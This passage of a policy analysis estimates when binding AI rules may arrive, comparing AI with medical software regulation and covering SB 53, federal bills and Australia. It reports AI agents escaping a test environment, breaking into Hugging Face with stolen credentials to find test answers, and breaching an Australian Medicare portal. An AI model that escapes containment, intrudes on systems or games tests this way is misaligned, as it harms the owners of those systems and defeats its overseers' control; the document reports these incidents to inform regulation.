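The adoption lag for these rules depends on when general-purpose AI came into wide use. The medical threshold for wide use, adoption by half of the relevant providers, doesn't suit a product that anyone can open in a browser. If wide use began in 2023, when ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users, the lag was about two years in Europe and three in California. The medical rate gives a 41 per cent chance of a rule within three years, so neither lag is surprising.

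It is unclear whether the United States will adopt a federal rule, and whether any American law will require a review before a model goes on sale. The medical software cases offer little help with the second question. Decision support and health records have gone a combined total of at least 16 years without a compulsory premarket review written for them. But even if the true chance of such a rule were as high as 19 per cent a year, none would appear in that time in about one case in 20.

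### Why a federal rule could take longer

No federal agency has authority to review a general-purpose AI model before its release, and FDA's power covers only products intended for medical use. Congress would therefore have to authorize such reviews first.

The two medical rules that arrived about a year after wide use both came from ONC, which already had the necessary authority. The device design and cybersecurity rules are closer to AI's situation because FDA needed a new statute for each. Their lags add up to as much as 30 years, which implies a 28 per cent chance of a rule within five years and about an even chance within ten. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are probably a better guide to the timing of a federal AI law than the main estimate is.

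AI has also spread faster than any of the medical technologies. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion users for the company as a whole. By comparison, American hospitals took five years to go from 9 to 59 per cent adoption of electronic records, even with subsidies. Fast adoption lengthens the measured lag because the count starts earlier. It also gives users and investors more to lose from a strict rule, which is the entrenchment Collingridge warned about.

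Competition with China gives opponents of binding AI rules an objection that makers of infusion pumps or record software could rarely raise. In early November 2026, President Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

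His opposition matters most until his term ends in January 2029, because a bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. At the state level, Dunne credits his December 2025 order, which threatened to withhold federal money, with rolling back or narrowing AI legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 53 gives way to federal law under its own terms.

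### Why it could come sooner

California, New York and the EU all passed AI laws before any AI disaster. Among the medical cases, only the device cybersecurity law clearly came before a disaster. The three governments also acted within a few years of ChatGPT's release, whereas Congress took about 14 years to respond to the laboratory attack on a defibrillator.

One reason may be that developers had already written much of the text. SB 53's findings state that the major companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that some did not report enough to protect the public. The law made that practice mandatory, much as FDA did with the voluntary standard ISO 13485 by adding it to its quality rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

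Resistance to state laws could speed up a federal one, because companies that dislike several sets of rules have a reason to support a single national set. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to override state laws for three years. In exchange, Dunne explains, developers would have to report on their safety measures and incidents, and federally licensed organisations would audit them. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

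In July Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Having a remedy already drafted helped several medical rules pass, and Congress now has more than one draft for AI. But *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that Congress has dozens of AI bills, and President Kennedy's device bill shows that a draft can go a long time without passing.

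The public also favours regulating AI more than it favoured regulating medical software, which most people never thought about. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI.

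### The Hugging Face hack and the limits of SB 53

AI companies have also begun to publicly report their own failures, which health record companies rarely did. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

In the best-known case in the United States, in July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment onto the open internet. According to KQED, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, after inferring that it might be storing the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

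California found that the hack did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report under SB 53, its new AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or does catastrophic damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without causing injury, but only if the deception happens outside certain tests and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The legislative analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm.

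This repeats a weakness of health record oversight. The Institute of Medicine wanted companies to report near misses as well as injuries. California's compulsory reporting system excludes the type of event it was most likely to receive reports about.

The hack meets most of the conditions for a triggering event. It was sudden, and people could trace it to one company. Remedies already existed in draft, including a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed it. The hack also led OpenAI, which had opposed the law, to ask the state to make it tougher (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

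The quickest official response relied on older laws. In a letter of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to a Politico story cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Prosecutors had likewise used general laws against eClinicalWorks and Practice Fusion where no safety rule fitted.

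New legislation is at an earlier stage. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills for safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Australia after the Medicare portal breach

Australia may be the clearest test of whether an incident can speed up a law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worry among officials.

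Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, so it barely counts as a documented harm. It is stronger as a focusing event because it revealed what an agent could do to a health database, and the public learned of it soon after ministers did. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new internal controls.

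On 10 November the government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it could impose "significant penalties" on companies that:

- breach mandatory safety and security duties
- refuse independent checks of their models
- fail to notify the government rapidly of a cybersecurity incident.

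The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. Under one of them, agencies would consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

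These are still plans, and the regulator does not yet exist. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new AI laws are expected from 2027. If the duties take effect that year, the harm lag will be between 7 and 18 months, far shorter than any in the medical table. The government intends to add the duties to national AI standards that were already planned, much as Congress added premarket clearance to the American drug bill in 1938. A government that controls parliament's agenda can also move faster than Congress, so a quick Australian law would be weak evidence of how soon the United States might act.

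### What experts expect

Experts have written more about what form AI rules should take than about when they will arrive, and published forecasts with dates are hard to find. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that more rules should follow SB 53. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early could lock in bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed. They think the law eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later rules. They also expect serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve. If they are right, the yearly chance of a new rule should rise, and a constant rate taken from medicine would underestimate it.

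Dunne compares AI regulation with product safety law in general, which supports the comparison with medical devices. The EU's AI Act and the Obernolte–Trahan draft both define a product, require a check against safety requirements before sale, and make companies report serious incidents. Dunne also thinks the three state laws may become a national standard without action by Congress, because developers will find it easier to follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

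AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. On this view, the long wait for premarket review of medical software is a poor guide to AI oversight, because lawmakers should not be aiming for premarket review of AI.

A more basic objection to the analogy is that injuries from medical software are scattered and hard to trace, whereas the catastrophes SB 53 describes would be sudden and obvious. If one happened, the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, which passed within 11 months of a disaster, would be a better guide to how soon binding rules would follow than any of the software cases. If AI's harms turn out to be small and scattered instead, the software cases are a good guide.

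Transparency rules also have a poor record in medicine. ONC repealed the source attributes rule partly for lack of evidence that anyone used the information, and SB 53 could be challenged on the same grounds. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The first summary may contain very little because the threshold for these incidents is so high.
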